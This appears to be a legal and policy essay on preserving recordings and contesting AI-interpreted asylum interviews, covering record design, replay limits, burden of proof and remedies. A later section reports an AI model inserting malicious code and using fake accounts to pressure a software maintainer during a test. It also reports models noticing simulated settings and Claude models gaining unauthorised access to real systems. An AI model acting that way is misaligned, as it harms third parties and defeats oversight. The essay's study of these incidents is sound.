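In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. Claimants can correct the record of the interview but never see the summary. If a claimant got her transcript corrected but the caseworker read a summary of the old one, the correction would not affect the decision.

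The file should contain the summary the caseworker opened and the reasons as the caseworker gave them at the time. Brandes proposes a check that flags any decision record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

The office also needs proof that nothing is missing. Nobody noticed for almost a year that a day of Tommie Craig's trial had disappeared, and software can also omit speech without anyone noticing. The program that Harrington and colleagues tested skipped eleven seconds of one recording, around fifty words. Of 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, it left out 12 without marking a gap and wrote something for the other 57. A separate recorder that the AI system can't control would reveal such gaps. The officer can help by stating aloud when the interview starts, breaks and ends, as the EUAA recommends.

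For the woman's answer, the record might look like this:

| What the office keeps | Sample entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Audio from her microphone: "Me soltaron" | Whether she said that the police released her |
| Rendering as delivered | Screen: "I got loose", replaced after a second by "I escaped". Voice: "I escaped" | What the officer read and heard before asking the next question |
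| Timing | Question at 10:14:02, answer at 10:14:07, English voice at 10:14:10 | Which question "I escaped" answered |
| Intermediate text | "Me solté" | Whether the software misheard her or mistranslated her |
| Version and settings | Model version, Spanish to English, noise filter on | Which test results apply, and whose interviews the same fault may have affected |
| Human edits | Officer added "from the police station" at 16:20 | Whether those words came from her, the software or the officer |
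| What the decision-maker saw | Caseworker opened the summary but not the transcript or audio, and the refusal cites her "escape" | Whether the error reached the decision |
| Completeness | Room recorder: 212 answers. System log: 212 answers | Whether she corrected the mistake later and the log missed it |

The right-hand column adapts a test that Brandes uses for decision records, which is to remove one answer, keep the others, and ask what a reader can no longer do. Losing the intermediate text is bearable, because the woman can still prove the error by comparing the audio with the English. But if only the audio is missing, the rest of this careful record makes the error look correct, because "I escaped" is a fair translation of "Me solté".

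Zhao advises auditors who can't answer a question to name the record that would have settled it, and to report the loss of that record as a separate failure. An office that has lost the audio should report that nobody can tell what she said because it didn't keep the recording, rather than report that it found no mistranslation.

### Notice, access, money and time

The woman has to know that the record exists. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell claimants that AI summarises their cases. She is unlikely to notice a mistake during the interview. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) explains that current AI interpreters normally deliver their most probable output, even when it is doubtful, without warning the listener. The office should tell her beforehand that an AI system is interpreting and that she can ask for the recording. It should tell her again when it refuses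 her claim, because she does not learn which word mattered until then.

She also needs access to the record. In *Suarez*, the court had an intact recording and would not let anyone use it. Older EU asylum rules, in the chapter *Basic Principles and Guarantees*, let each country decide whether to record at all. Under the current regulation, applicants and their lawyers must receive the written report or transcript in good time before the decision, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2025) confirms. The EUAA adds that they must have access to the recording in an appeal. The Nicaraguan woman's transcript is in the office's language, so it contains "I escaped" and no Spanish, and she may not hear the recording that proves it wrong until she appeals a rejection.

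Reading the transcript back to her would probably help. DataGuidance's *Italy* describes a 2024 draft decree under which software transcribes the interview into Italian and the applicant then hears it in a language they understand. She would hear "I escaped" as "Me escapé" and object. But reading back can hide an error if the same software makes the same mistake in both directions. It could translate "I was pretending to pay" back to "Pretendía pagar" for the man with the coat, and he would confirm a false confession because it matched what he had said.

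The EUAA's advice for lost recordings has the same weakness. If the applicant has confirmed the written record and no doubt remains about its content, the office may rely on it. Otherwise it should repeat the interview. This rule is sound when an independent interpreter reads the record back to the applicant, but much less so when the original AI system does.

Someone must pay for a second translation. Arben Kuqo and Daniel Figueroa both had recordings that nobody translated for them, and Massachusetts prosecutors refused to pay for a transcript of Portillo's interview. Publicly funding a translation of only the disputed answer and a few minutes on either side would cost far less than translating everything. The EUAA suggests adding time markers during the interview at important points, such as when the applicant describes their fear of return, which would let the translator find the passage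 quickly.

The translator should listen to the recording before seeing the AI's transcript, because reading a wrong word can make a listener hear it. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, missed several of the software's errors in their first rounds of checking. They cite a pilot study in which fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. A translator who has just read "Me solté" may well hear it under the noise of the scraping chair.

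The record must last at least as long as the applicant can challenge the decision. According to the EUAA, EU countries must keep recordings of asylum interviews for ten years after the final decision or until the person becomes a citizen of a member state, whichever comes first. That is much longer than the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months. The office should keep the software's intermediate text as long as the audio, because it will need that text to explain how a mistake in the recorded interview happened.

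The EU rule does not require registration and screening interviews, which come at the start of the process, to be recorded. In Aymo's case, the word "escaped" first appeared in an interview at the border. An office should record any conversation that it might later quote against the applicant.

### Why running the system again is not enough

An asylum office that deletes the audio to save space cannot rerun the interview if someone complains, even if it keeps the software. The saved text "Me solté" cannot replace her audio because it already contains the mistake.

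If the office keeps the audio but not the English that the officer heard, replay (a new run of the system on preserved inputs) can't reliably recover that English. Suppliers withdraw old models and alter current ones. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) warns that a model with the same name may give different outputs later if the supplier has changed the model or the computers it runs on. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, likewise calls re-running a prompt next month "a new experiment."

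Outputs can vary even if nobody changes anything. Language models have a temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects their choice of words. At zero, a model should pick the most likely word every time. *GYROval* (2026) reports a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 identical runs at zero. The variation came from the way computers process requests in batches. Special software made all 1,000 answers identical, but such measures reduce the amount of work a system can handle by roughly a third. An office with its own computers could accept that loss of capacity. Hosted services currently don't guarantee their customers identical answers.

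Most of these differences are probably harmless. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models (2026)*, repeated answers from an older model, GPT-4o mini, had an average word-overlap score of 0.89 out of 1. But the woman's case depends on a single verb, and changing it would hardly affect such a score.

Suppose the software gets "soltaron" wrong in one run out of five. A single rerun then has an 80% chance of producing "They released me", and the office may conclude that nothing went wrong. Ten reruns would all be correct about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Suppose instead that the scraping chair causes the error every time. The rerun produces "I escaped" again, and the office may take the match as confirmation, though it shows only that the error is consistent. The same noise might also cause the error in a different AI system.

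Replay is still useful for finding causes. An engineer could reduce the chair noise in the recording and run it through the software many times. If the software then usually wrote "Me soltaron", the noise probably caused the error. *NovaFabric* separates inspecting a saved run, which changes nothing, from running a task again with the saved model answers. It also has an experimental mode for substituting a different answer to see what follows.

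Such tests also require the original instructions. The Home Office would not publish the instructions for its summarising tool, so Illingworth reconstructed them and ran the reconstructed version a hundred times. These runs can show how much such summaries vary, but not what a caseworker read about a particular applicant.

### Privacy and people who say less

An archive of asylum interviews contains the voices of people who fled because someone wanted to find them. Officials may also find new uses for it. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) describes software that compares an applicant's accent with a database of voices to produce evidence about where they come from. The Nicaraguan woman might agree to a recording so that someone could check a verb, and the office might then use it to question whether she is Nicaraguan.

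This objection justifies strict limits on how the recording is used, but not deleting it, because without the audio she has no answer to "I escaped". The law should restrict its use to disputes about what people said in the interview. Leaving this to each organisation's judgement would be risky. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and only 18% agreed that possible reuse of the data was a concern for their record-keeping.

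Some designers protect privacy by keeping less. The program in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* normally stores only fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. A fingerprint could prove that her lawyer's copy of the audio is genuine, but it can't replace the recording, because nobody can turn it back into "Me soltaron". For a separate record used to check for completeness, Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the check needs. A list of the times when somebody spoke could reveal a missing answer without storing her words twice.

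Recording may also make applicants guarded. The EUAA expects this particularly from people describing gender-based violence or their sexuality, and from those who fear that their government will hear what they said. It proposes explaining the purpose and confidentiality of the recording more fully. Applicants cannot opt out of being recorded, and the office may treat a claim as withdrawn if the applicant refuses to answer without good reason.

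Reassurance won't persuade everyone, and a woman who leaves out a rape at her first interview may look inconsistent when she mentions it later. But she would have much the same fear if an officer typed her answers, because the interview produces a written record either way. The recording adds her voice, which is a real drawback, but the office can reduce it by limiting who may listen. The officer should also note any worry she expresses about the microphone, so that a later reader does not take her caution as a sign that she made up her account.

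Private talks with a lawyer need firmer protection. The EUAA recommends pausing the recorder during breaks and stating the time before and after. If the recorder keeps running, officials must make sure nobody speaks near it. These precautions may be enough when lawyer and client share a language. But if they have to use the office's AI interpreter, that system can still keep its own log while the room recorder is paused.

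The lawyer should therefore have a separate interpreting service whose records the office can't open. Both the client and the other side may later want those records. In Ponce's case, the State tried to save the plea by proving what his lawyer had told him in private.

### Cost, and staff who alter records

Storage is the cheapest part of recording interviews. At 64,000 bits a second for each of two microphones, a three-hour interview takes about 173 megabytes, so 10,000 interviews would fit on a two-terabyte disk. Backups would multiply the space needed. The EUAA warns that offices may need vast storage space, and its guide also calls for secure systems, technical support and trained staff, which will probably cost more than the disks. A small office may struggle to pay for all this, but an office that saves money by using AI instead of interpreters can reasonably spend some of the savings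 on checking the AI.

Record-keeping can also change how staff behave. Of the 100 people whom Chappidi and colleagues surveyed, 58 agreed that it had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet performance targets and reversing them after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and worked in many industries, so the 23% figure can't be assumed to apply to asylum officers. The finding still complicates the case for better records. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, who support better records, helped write both this study and the earlier proposal for reviewable decisions.

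Staff have little opportunity to alter most of the eight items, because machines capture them automatically. If an officer rewrote "I escaped" after a complaint, the original transcript, the edit and the room recording would all remain. Managers can also remove a motive for altering the records by not using them to rank officers by speed. An officer could still ask an important question in the corridor before the recorder starts. The woman could report that conversation, and the office should not rely on anything it claims she said there.

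### Sealed storage and timed deletion

Much of the remaining risk depends on who can open the files. The EUAA recommends encryption, access only for people who need it, and a log of who opened each recording, when and why. Officials should lock each file after saving it. They may delete material only in exceptional cases defined beforehand, such as a private conversation during a break, and must record who approved the deletion, who made it, why, and what they removed.

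An office could go further and seal the audio. Caseworkers would normally use the written record, and the system would open the recording only for a stated reason, such as the applicant's complaint or an apparent contradiction. Sealing makes casual listening and undisclosed reuse harder. It would also prevent a conscientious caseworker from catching an error by chance, so the rules must make the recording easy to open when a refusal would depend on one word. The applicant's request should be enough, without proof of a mistake, because she may need the recording to find one.

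Encryption can fail and expose stolen records, so when the retention period ends, the office should erase the audio, the intermediate text, the transcripts and the backups together. A transcript of her account could endanger her almost as much as a recording of her voice. The office should keep a short note of the deletion date and the rule it applied, so that anyone who asks later can tell whether a recording was deleted on schedule or lost.

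## Who must prove an error, and when it changes the decision

If an asylum office loses the recording of the Nicaraguan woman's interview, nobody can establish whether she said "Me soltaron" or "Me solté". The office still has to decide her claim, so the burden of proof determines which side loses the dispute over that answer.

Courts have assigned the burden of proof in different ways. Riad Aymo had to prove both that the interpreting was bad and that better interpreting would have made a difference. In *Cunningham*, the prosecutor had to prove that the interpreter's obvious mistakes were harmless. Quoc Dung Tran had to prove only a real lapse in the interpreting during an important part of his trial.

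| What each side must prove | Who wins without a recording | What the institution gains by recording |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant proves error and harm | Usually the institution | Little, because it usually wins anyway |
| The claimant proves error, and the institution proves that it was harmless | The claimant if the transcript reveals the error, otherwise the institution | A chance to save decisions that contain visible errors |
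| The claimant proves a serious breach | The claimant if other evidence reveals the breach, otherwise the institution | Proof that an alleged lapse did not happen, but no excuse for one that did |

An institution that cared only about winning would have little reason to record if claimants had to prove everything. The rule in *Tran* also gives it less reason to record than the rule in *Cunningham*, because under *Tran* it cannot use a tape to defend the verdict by showing that a proved lapse did no harm. However, *Tran* gives it a stronger reason to hire a good interpreter.

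All three approaches require the claimant to prove the mistake first, so none would help the man with the coat if he had no tape.

### Hovland's proposal to make prosecutors prove accuracy

In 1993, Debra Hovland, then a law student at the University of Minnesota, proposed a way around this problem in *Errors in Interpretation*. Prosecutors would have to show that the interpretation was "substantially accurate" as part of proving their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

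Her article begins with a story that a Washington State task force collected but did not vouch for. A Mexican farm worker claimed compensation for a back injury. He used *cintura* to mean his lower back, but his Salvadoran interpreter translated it as "waist". When the judge questioned him, he denied having any injury except to his back. The judge found him inconsistent and evasive, and he lost.

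Hovland argued that defendants who appeal over interpreting errors rarely win because they cannot produce concrete evidence of the mistake. She wanted courts to tape every interpreted hearing and check the tapes routinely, whether or not anyone appealed. She also wanted to drop the requirement to object in time and relax plain error review. But she accepted that courts must treat some inaccuracy as harmless, since otherwise they could never convict anyone who needed an interpreter.

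Her proposal would give prosecutors a strong reason to ask for a tape, though the court usually controls the equipment. But "substantially accurate" is a problem. The man's interpreter might have translated two hundred answers correctly and mistranslated only "Pretendía pagar", and a prosecutor could truthfully call that interpretation substantially accurate. The test would protect the man only if it applied to the disputed answer instead of the whole hearing.

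Proving the accuracy of every answer would also waste money, because nobody disputes most of them. The duty need only begin once the defendant identifies an answer and says what was wrong with it. Courts could keep the objection rule but excuse people who had no way of noticing the error, as the Canadian judge did in *Mah*, while still expecting a prompt complaint from those who did notice.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system's operator, not the person contesting a decision, should have to show that the decision was fair and followed the relevant rules.

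### Who should bear the risk of a missing recording

A narrower rule would place the risk of a missing record on whoever controlled the recording. Only the asylum office can decide whether to record the interview and how to protect the file. If the woman loses whenever the file is missing, the office saves money by not recording and bears none of the consequences of the uncertainty it creates. Deciding against the office instead would give it a reason to record the next interview.

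If the office loses on this point, the only consequence should be that it cannot use "I escaped" against her. It would not have to accept that she said "They released me", or to grant her asylum. The Ninth Circuit already takes a similar approach to differences between unrecorded border interviews and later testimony.

The same rule can count against a claimant. YR wrote his letter in Arabic and had ChatGPT translate it, so he controlled both the original and the ChatGPT conversation. If he deleted them and a dispute arose about the word "distinguished", the Home Office should not have to prove what the Arabic said.

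An office can also lose a recording innocently, such as when a flood destroys a server. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood*, a criminal defendant must show bad faith. But Youngblood was asking the courts to end a prosecution, while the woman needs only a new interview or a decision that ignores one sentence. She did nothing wrong either, and she has much more to lose than the office, so the office's honesty should affect only whether it faces a further penalty. If officials deliberately deleted the file, a judge could reasonably infer that the recording would have supported her.

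Small organisations find it harder to preserve records. A housing charity with three employees may use a phone app to interview a Dari-speaking tenant, and it cannot run a secure archive like a government department's. It can still save the audio and text of an important conversation. If even that is too difficult, it can have a human interpreter confirm the tenant's answer before refusing her a home. Limited resources are a good reason to record fewer routine conversations, but not to let a family lose its housing over one machine-translated sentence that nobody can check.

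Some people would take advantage of the rule. A man who regrets a truthful answer might learn that the recording is missing and claim that the software mistranslated him. The office can require him to say what his original words were, and to complain soon after he learns which answer counted against him. If he waits until the office has deleted the recording on schedule, he should bear the risk. A good liar could still meet these conditions when there is no recording to contradict him.

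### How many errors people could prove

Suppose AI systems handle 10,000 exchanges, and 200 contain an error that changes the outcome. If the office records 30% of the exchanges and 20% of the affected people notice the error, only 12 of the 200 affected people could prove what happened.

| Exchanges recorded | Affected people who notice | Errors they can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 200 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12 |
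| 100% | 20% | 200 × 1 × 0.2 = 40 |
| 30% | 60% | 200 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 36 |
| 100% | 60% | 200 × 1 × 0.6 = 120 |

Recording everything raises the number of people who can prove an error to 40, but the other 160 still do not know that anything went wrong. Telling people about the recording and reading the transcript back to them might raise the share who notice an error to 60%, so 120 could prove their errors.

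This is optimistic because it assumes that every recording is clear and that everyone who notices an error complains and gets a translator. It also treats recording and noticing an error as independent, although people who can listen to a recording are more likely to notice one.

The calculation can also test the worry about false claims. Suppose the office records 30% of exchanges, 40 people notice real errors, and another 100 complain about answers that the system translated correctly. Some of the 100 are lying, and others are mistaken. The office has recordings for 12 of the real errors and 30 of the unfounded complaints.

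If claimants bear the risk of a missing recording, 28 people with real errors get nothing. Shifting the risk to the office gives those 28 people new interviews, along with 70 people whose complaints are unfounded. With full recording, the office can correct all 40 errors and reject all 100 unfounded complaints, whichever side bears the risk. An office that objects to paying for 70 unnecessary interviews can therefore avoid most of that expense by keeping its recordings.

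### A right to contest AI decisions

Most legal scholarship on this subject concerns decisions that AI systems make or recommend, such as refusing a loan, rather than translations. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued in *The Right to Contest AI* that people in the United States should have an individual right to challenge such decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. American proposals at the time focused on regulating whole systems in advance.

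Kaminski and Urban classify contestation systems along two axes. The first separates contestation rules, which set details such as deadlines and notices beforehand, from contestation standards, which establish only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to others. The second separates systems that provide only a procedure from those that also establish the substantive grounds on which a challenge can succeed.

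A detailed rule would suit mistranslations better. A woman who has no lawyer and does not speak the official language cannot be expected to work out an unwritten procedure. The rule could start her deadline when she gets access to the recording and specify who pays for the translator. The ground for her challenge is also easy to state, since it is that the translation did not match what she said.

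*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 1 of 11 when they had no access to evidence about the system and in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access.

These figures do not show that access causes success. Stewart warns that the way cases reach court almost certainly explains much of the difference. One researcher also did all the coding, and in borderline cases counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do.

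Access was not always enough, either. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because a US law, Section 230, protected the platforms from liability. In Efren Diaz's case, the court ordered a full translation of his hearing but still upheld his plea.

Stewart distinguishes an explanation from the means to challenge it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act offers only the explanation. Stewart also proposes letting people change the information given to a decision system and see whether the result changes. This could help show whether the mistake in the Nicaraguan woman's case affected the decision, but it would not reveal what she said in her interview.

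### Correcting the answer and running the decision again

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe when wrong information should overturn an automated decision. They assume that the program decides correctly if its information is correct. A person can then contest a decision by proving the true information, provided the program would have decided differently with it. They also recommend "what-if" access, which would let the person try a limited number of alternative inputs.

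In the case where the AI agent entered a man's yearly income as his monthly income, suppose he earns $12,000 a year and the limit for benefits is $2,000 a month. The program compares $12,000 with the limit and refuses him. It would approve him with the correct monthly figure of $1,000, so the error changed the decision. If he earned $30,000 a year, the correct monthly figure would be $2,500 and the program would refuse him either way, so the error would be harmless.

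Ordinary explanations are less useful for this purpose. Freiesleben and colleagues show that common methods of explaining an AI decision may reveal that the program makes mistakes about people similar to the affected person without showing that it made one about that person.

A language model that assesses asylum claims is harder to test than an income limit, because its answers can vary. An engineer would run the woman's file many times with "I escaped" and many times with "They released me", changing nothing else. Suppose the model refuses her in 90 of 100 runs with the wrong answer. The burden of proof may then decide what the corrected runs mean:

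| Refusals in 100 corrected runs | If she must show that a different result was likely | If the office must prove harmlessness beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | She wins | She wins |
| 85 | She loses | She probably wins |
| 100 | She loses | The office probably wins |

With 85 refusals, the corrected answer would still have given her about a 15% chance of a better result. She could not show from this that a different result was likely, but it leaves a reasonable doubt about whether the error was harmless.

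The engineer can also use the runs with the wrong answer to check the test itself. If the model refused her in only 10 of those 100 runs, the engineer should suspect that the replay left out something that influenced the original decision.

### What happened when researchers replayed an AI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has used this method to investigate a real incident. AISI (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to put malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July. The model had also made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

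During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real outsider. The researchers used the model's transcript to summarize its work up to just before it submitted the code. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was real and let the model continue. Another program simulated the responses from websites and other tools, so the model could not affect the real internet.

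Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even after the researchers made 16 such edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model's mistake about the maintainer seems to have been what courts call harmless error, because correcting it did not change what the model did.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. With enough edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked anyway when they let it continue. An asylum office therefore should not ask an AI system whether a mistranslated answer affected its decision, because the system may give a sensible reply that does not match how it decides.

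The method is limited because the model resumed from an edited summary instead of the full original transcript, and the experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks. Models also sometimes detected that the setting was simulated, which can change how they behave. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it did so too often. They also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

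Replaying an interview would be harder still, because a corrected answer changes the conversation that follows. An officer who read "They released me" might have asked who released the woman and what they told her. If the office invented her answers, as a program could invent website responses for Mythos 5, it would be making up evidence. Replay can therefore test a decision based on a finished file much better than the interview that produced the file.

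### Why nobody can replay a caseworker

People made most of the decisions in the court cases, and a person cannot repeat a decision as if for the first time. A caseworker who read "I escaped" remembers the word, her refusal and the complaint that followed. Given the corrected file, she may defend her earlier decision or overcompensate for the mistake.

A lawyer or an appeal judge can question the caseworker, whereas an algorithm, as Stewart points out, cannot testify. But the caseworker would have to guess what she would have decided without the error, and an honest guess could still be wrong. The office could instead give the original file to ten new caseworkers and the corrected file to another ten. This could show whether the incorrect word tends to influence caseworkers, but not whether it influenced the original caseworker.

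The problem remains when AI only assists the person deciding. Engineers can correct the translation and check whether the AI summary changes, but they cannot rerun that person's reading of the summary. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that contesting a decision becomes more complicated when a human has the final say, because the person affected also needs to understand how the human used the machine's recommendation.

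The best evidence is usually what the caseworker wrote at the time. If she cited the escape in her reasons, the office should have to prove that the mistake made no difference. If the software only got the colour of a bus wrong and she never mentioned the bus, the office should be able to prove that easily.

In doubtful cases, the office should have a different caseworker decide again. Rereading a corrected asylum file takes much less work than a second trial, and probably less than arguing about what the first caseworker would have decided.

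### Remedies for the person who complained

The office should first correct the error everywhere it appears. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits a mistake but never updates its record. "I escaped" may have spread from the woman's transcript to the AI summary, the refusal letter and another agency's database. The office should mark the old version as wrong instead of erasing it, because she may need it to prove why the refusal was mistaken.

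Correcting the answer is enough if the mistake affected only that answer and the recording shows what she meant. If the mistake changed the questions that followed, she needs a new interview with a different interpreter or system, much as Riad Aymo needed a new hearing.

Excluding the old record makes sense when nobody can separate the person's words from the errors, as with the answers the police intern supplied to Mihail Lujan. The office must also exclude summaries and notes based on that record, or "I escaped" will still reach the next caseworker. But the woman should be able to keep the parts that help her. She may have given a clear account of the protest in the same interview, and she should not have to repeat it just because the software got one verb wrong.

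*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" and argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the information required for it. A reviewer who can read only the English transcript would be relying on the same text that contains the error.

### Checking other people's cases

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that challenging one government decision can uncover systemic errors. Human interpreters can repeat their mistakes too, but one version of a translation program may handle thousands of interviews. If the program turns "Me soltaron" into "I escaped" whenever the room is noisy, the office should look for other refusals that mention an escape and listen to the recordings of those answers.

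Such a review could also help people who never noticed an error. In the calculation, 160 of the 200 people did not know about the mistake, so they could not complain even with full recording. If the same software fault had affected 50 of them, one successful complaint could help the office find all 50.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large review that found three incidents but missed a fourth. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

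Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence, although Claude might overlook some of the same things as the models it was checking.

An asylum office could use a similar two-stage search, in which Spanish speakers listen to the flagged answers. It would need a complete list of the interviews each software version handled, because even a careful search of an incomplete list would miss people, for the same reason that Anthropic's first search missed an incident. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also recommends periodic reviews of recurring issues, which could reveal patterns in complaints that look minor individually.

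*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for the law to recognise several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, so that groups could demand this kind of scrutiny themselves. An association of Oromo speakers, for example, could ask for tests of an interpreting system without first finding an applicant willing to challenge a refusal.

Many of the people a review identifies will have missed their deadline to appeal. The office should contact them and reopen their cases itself, because a letter admitting the mistake will not help someone who can no longer challenge the decision.
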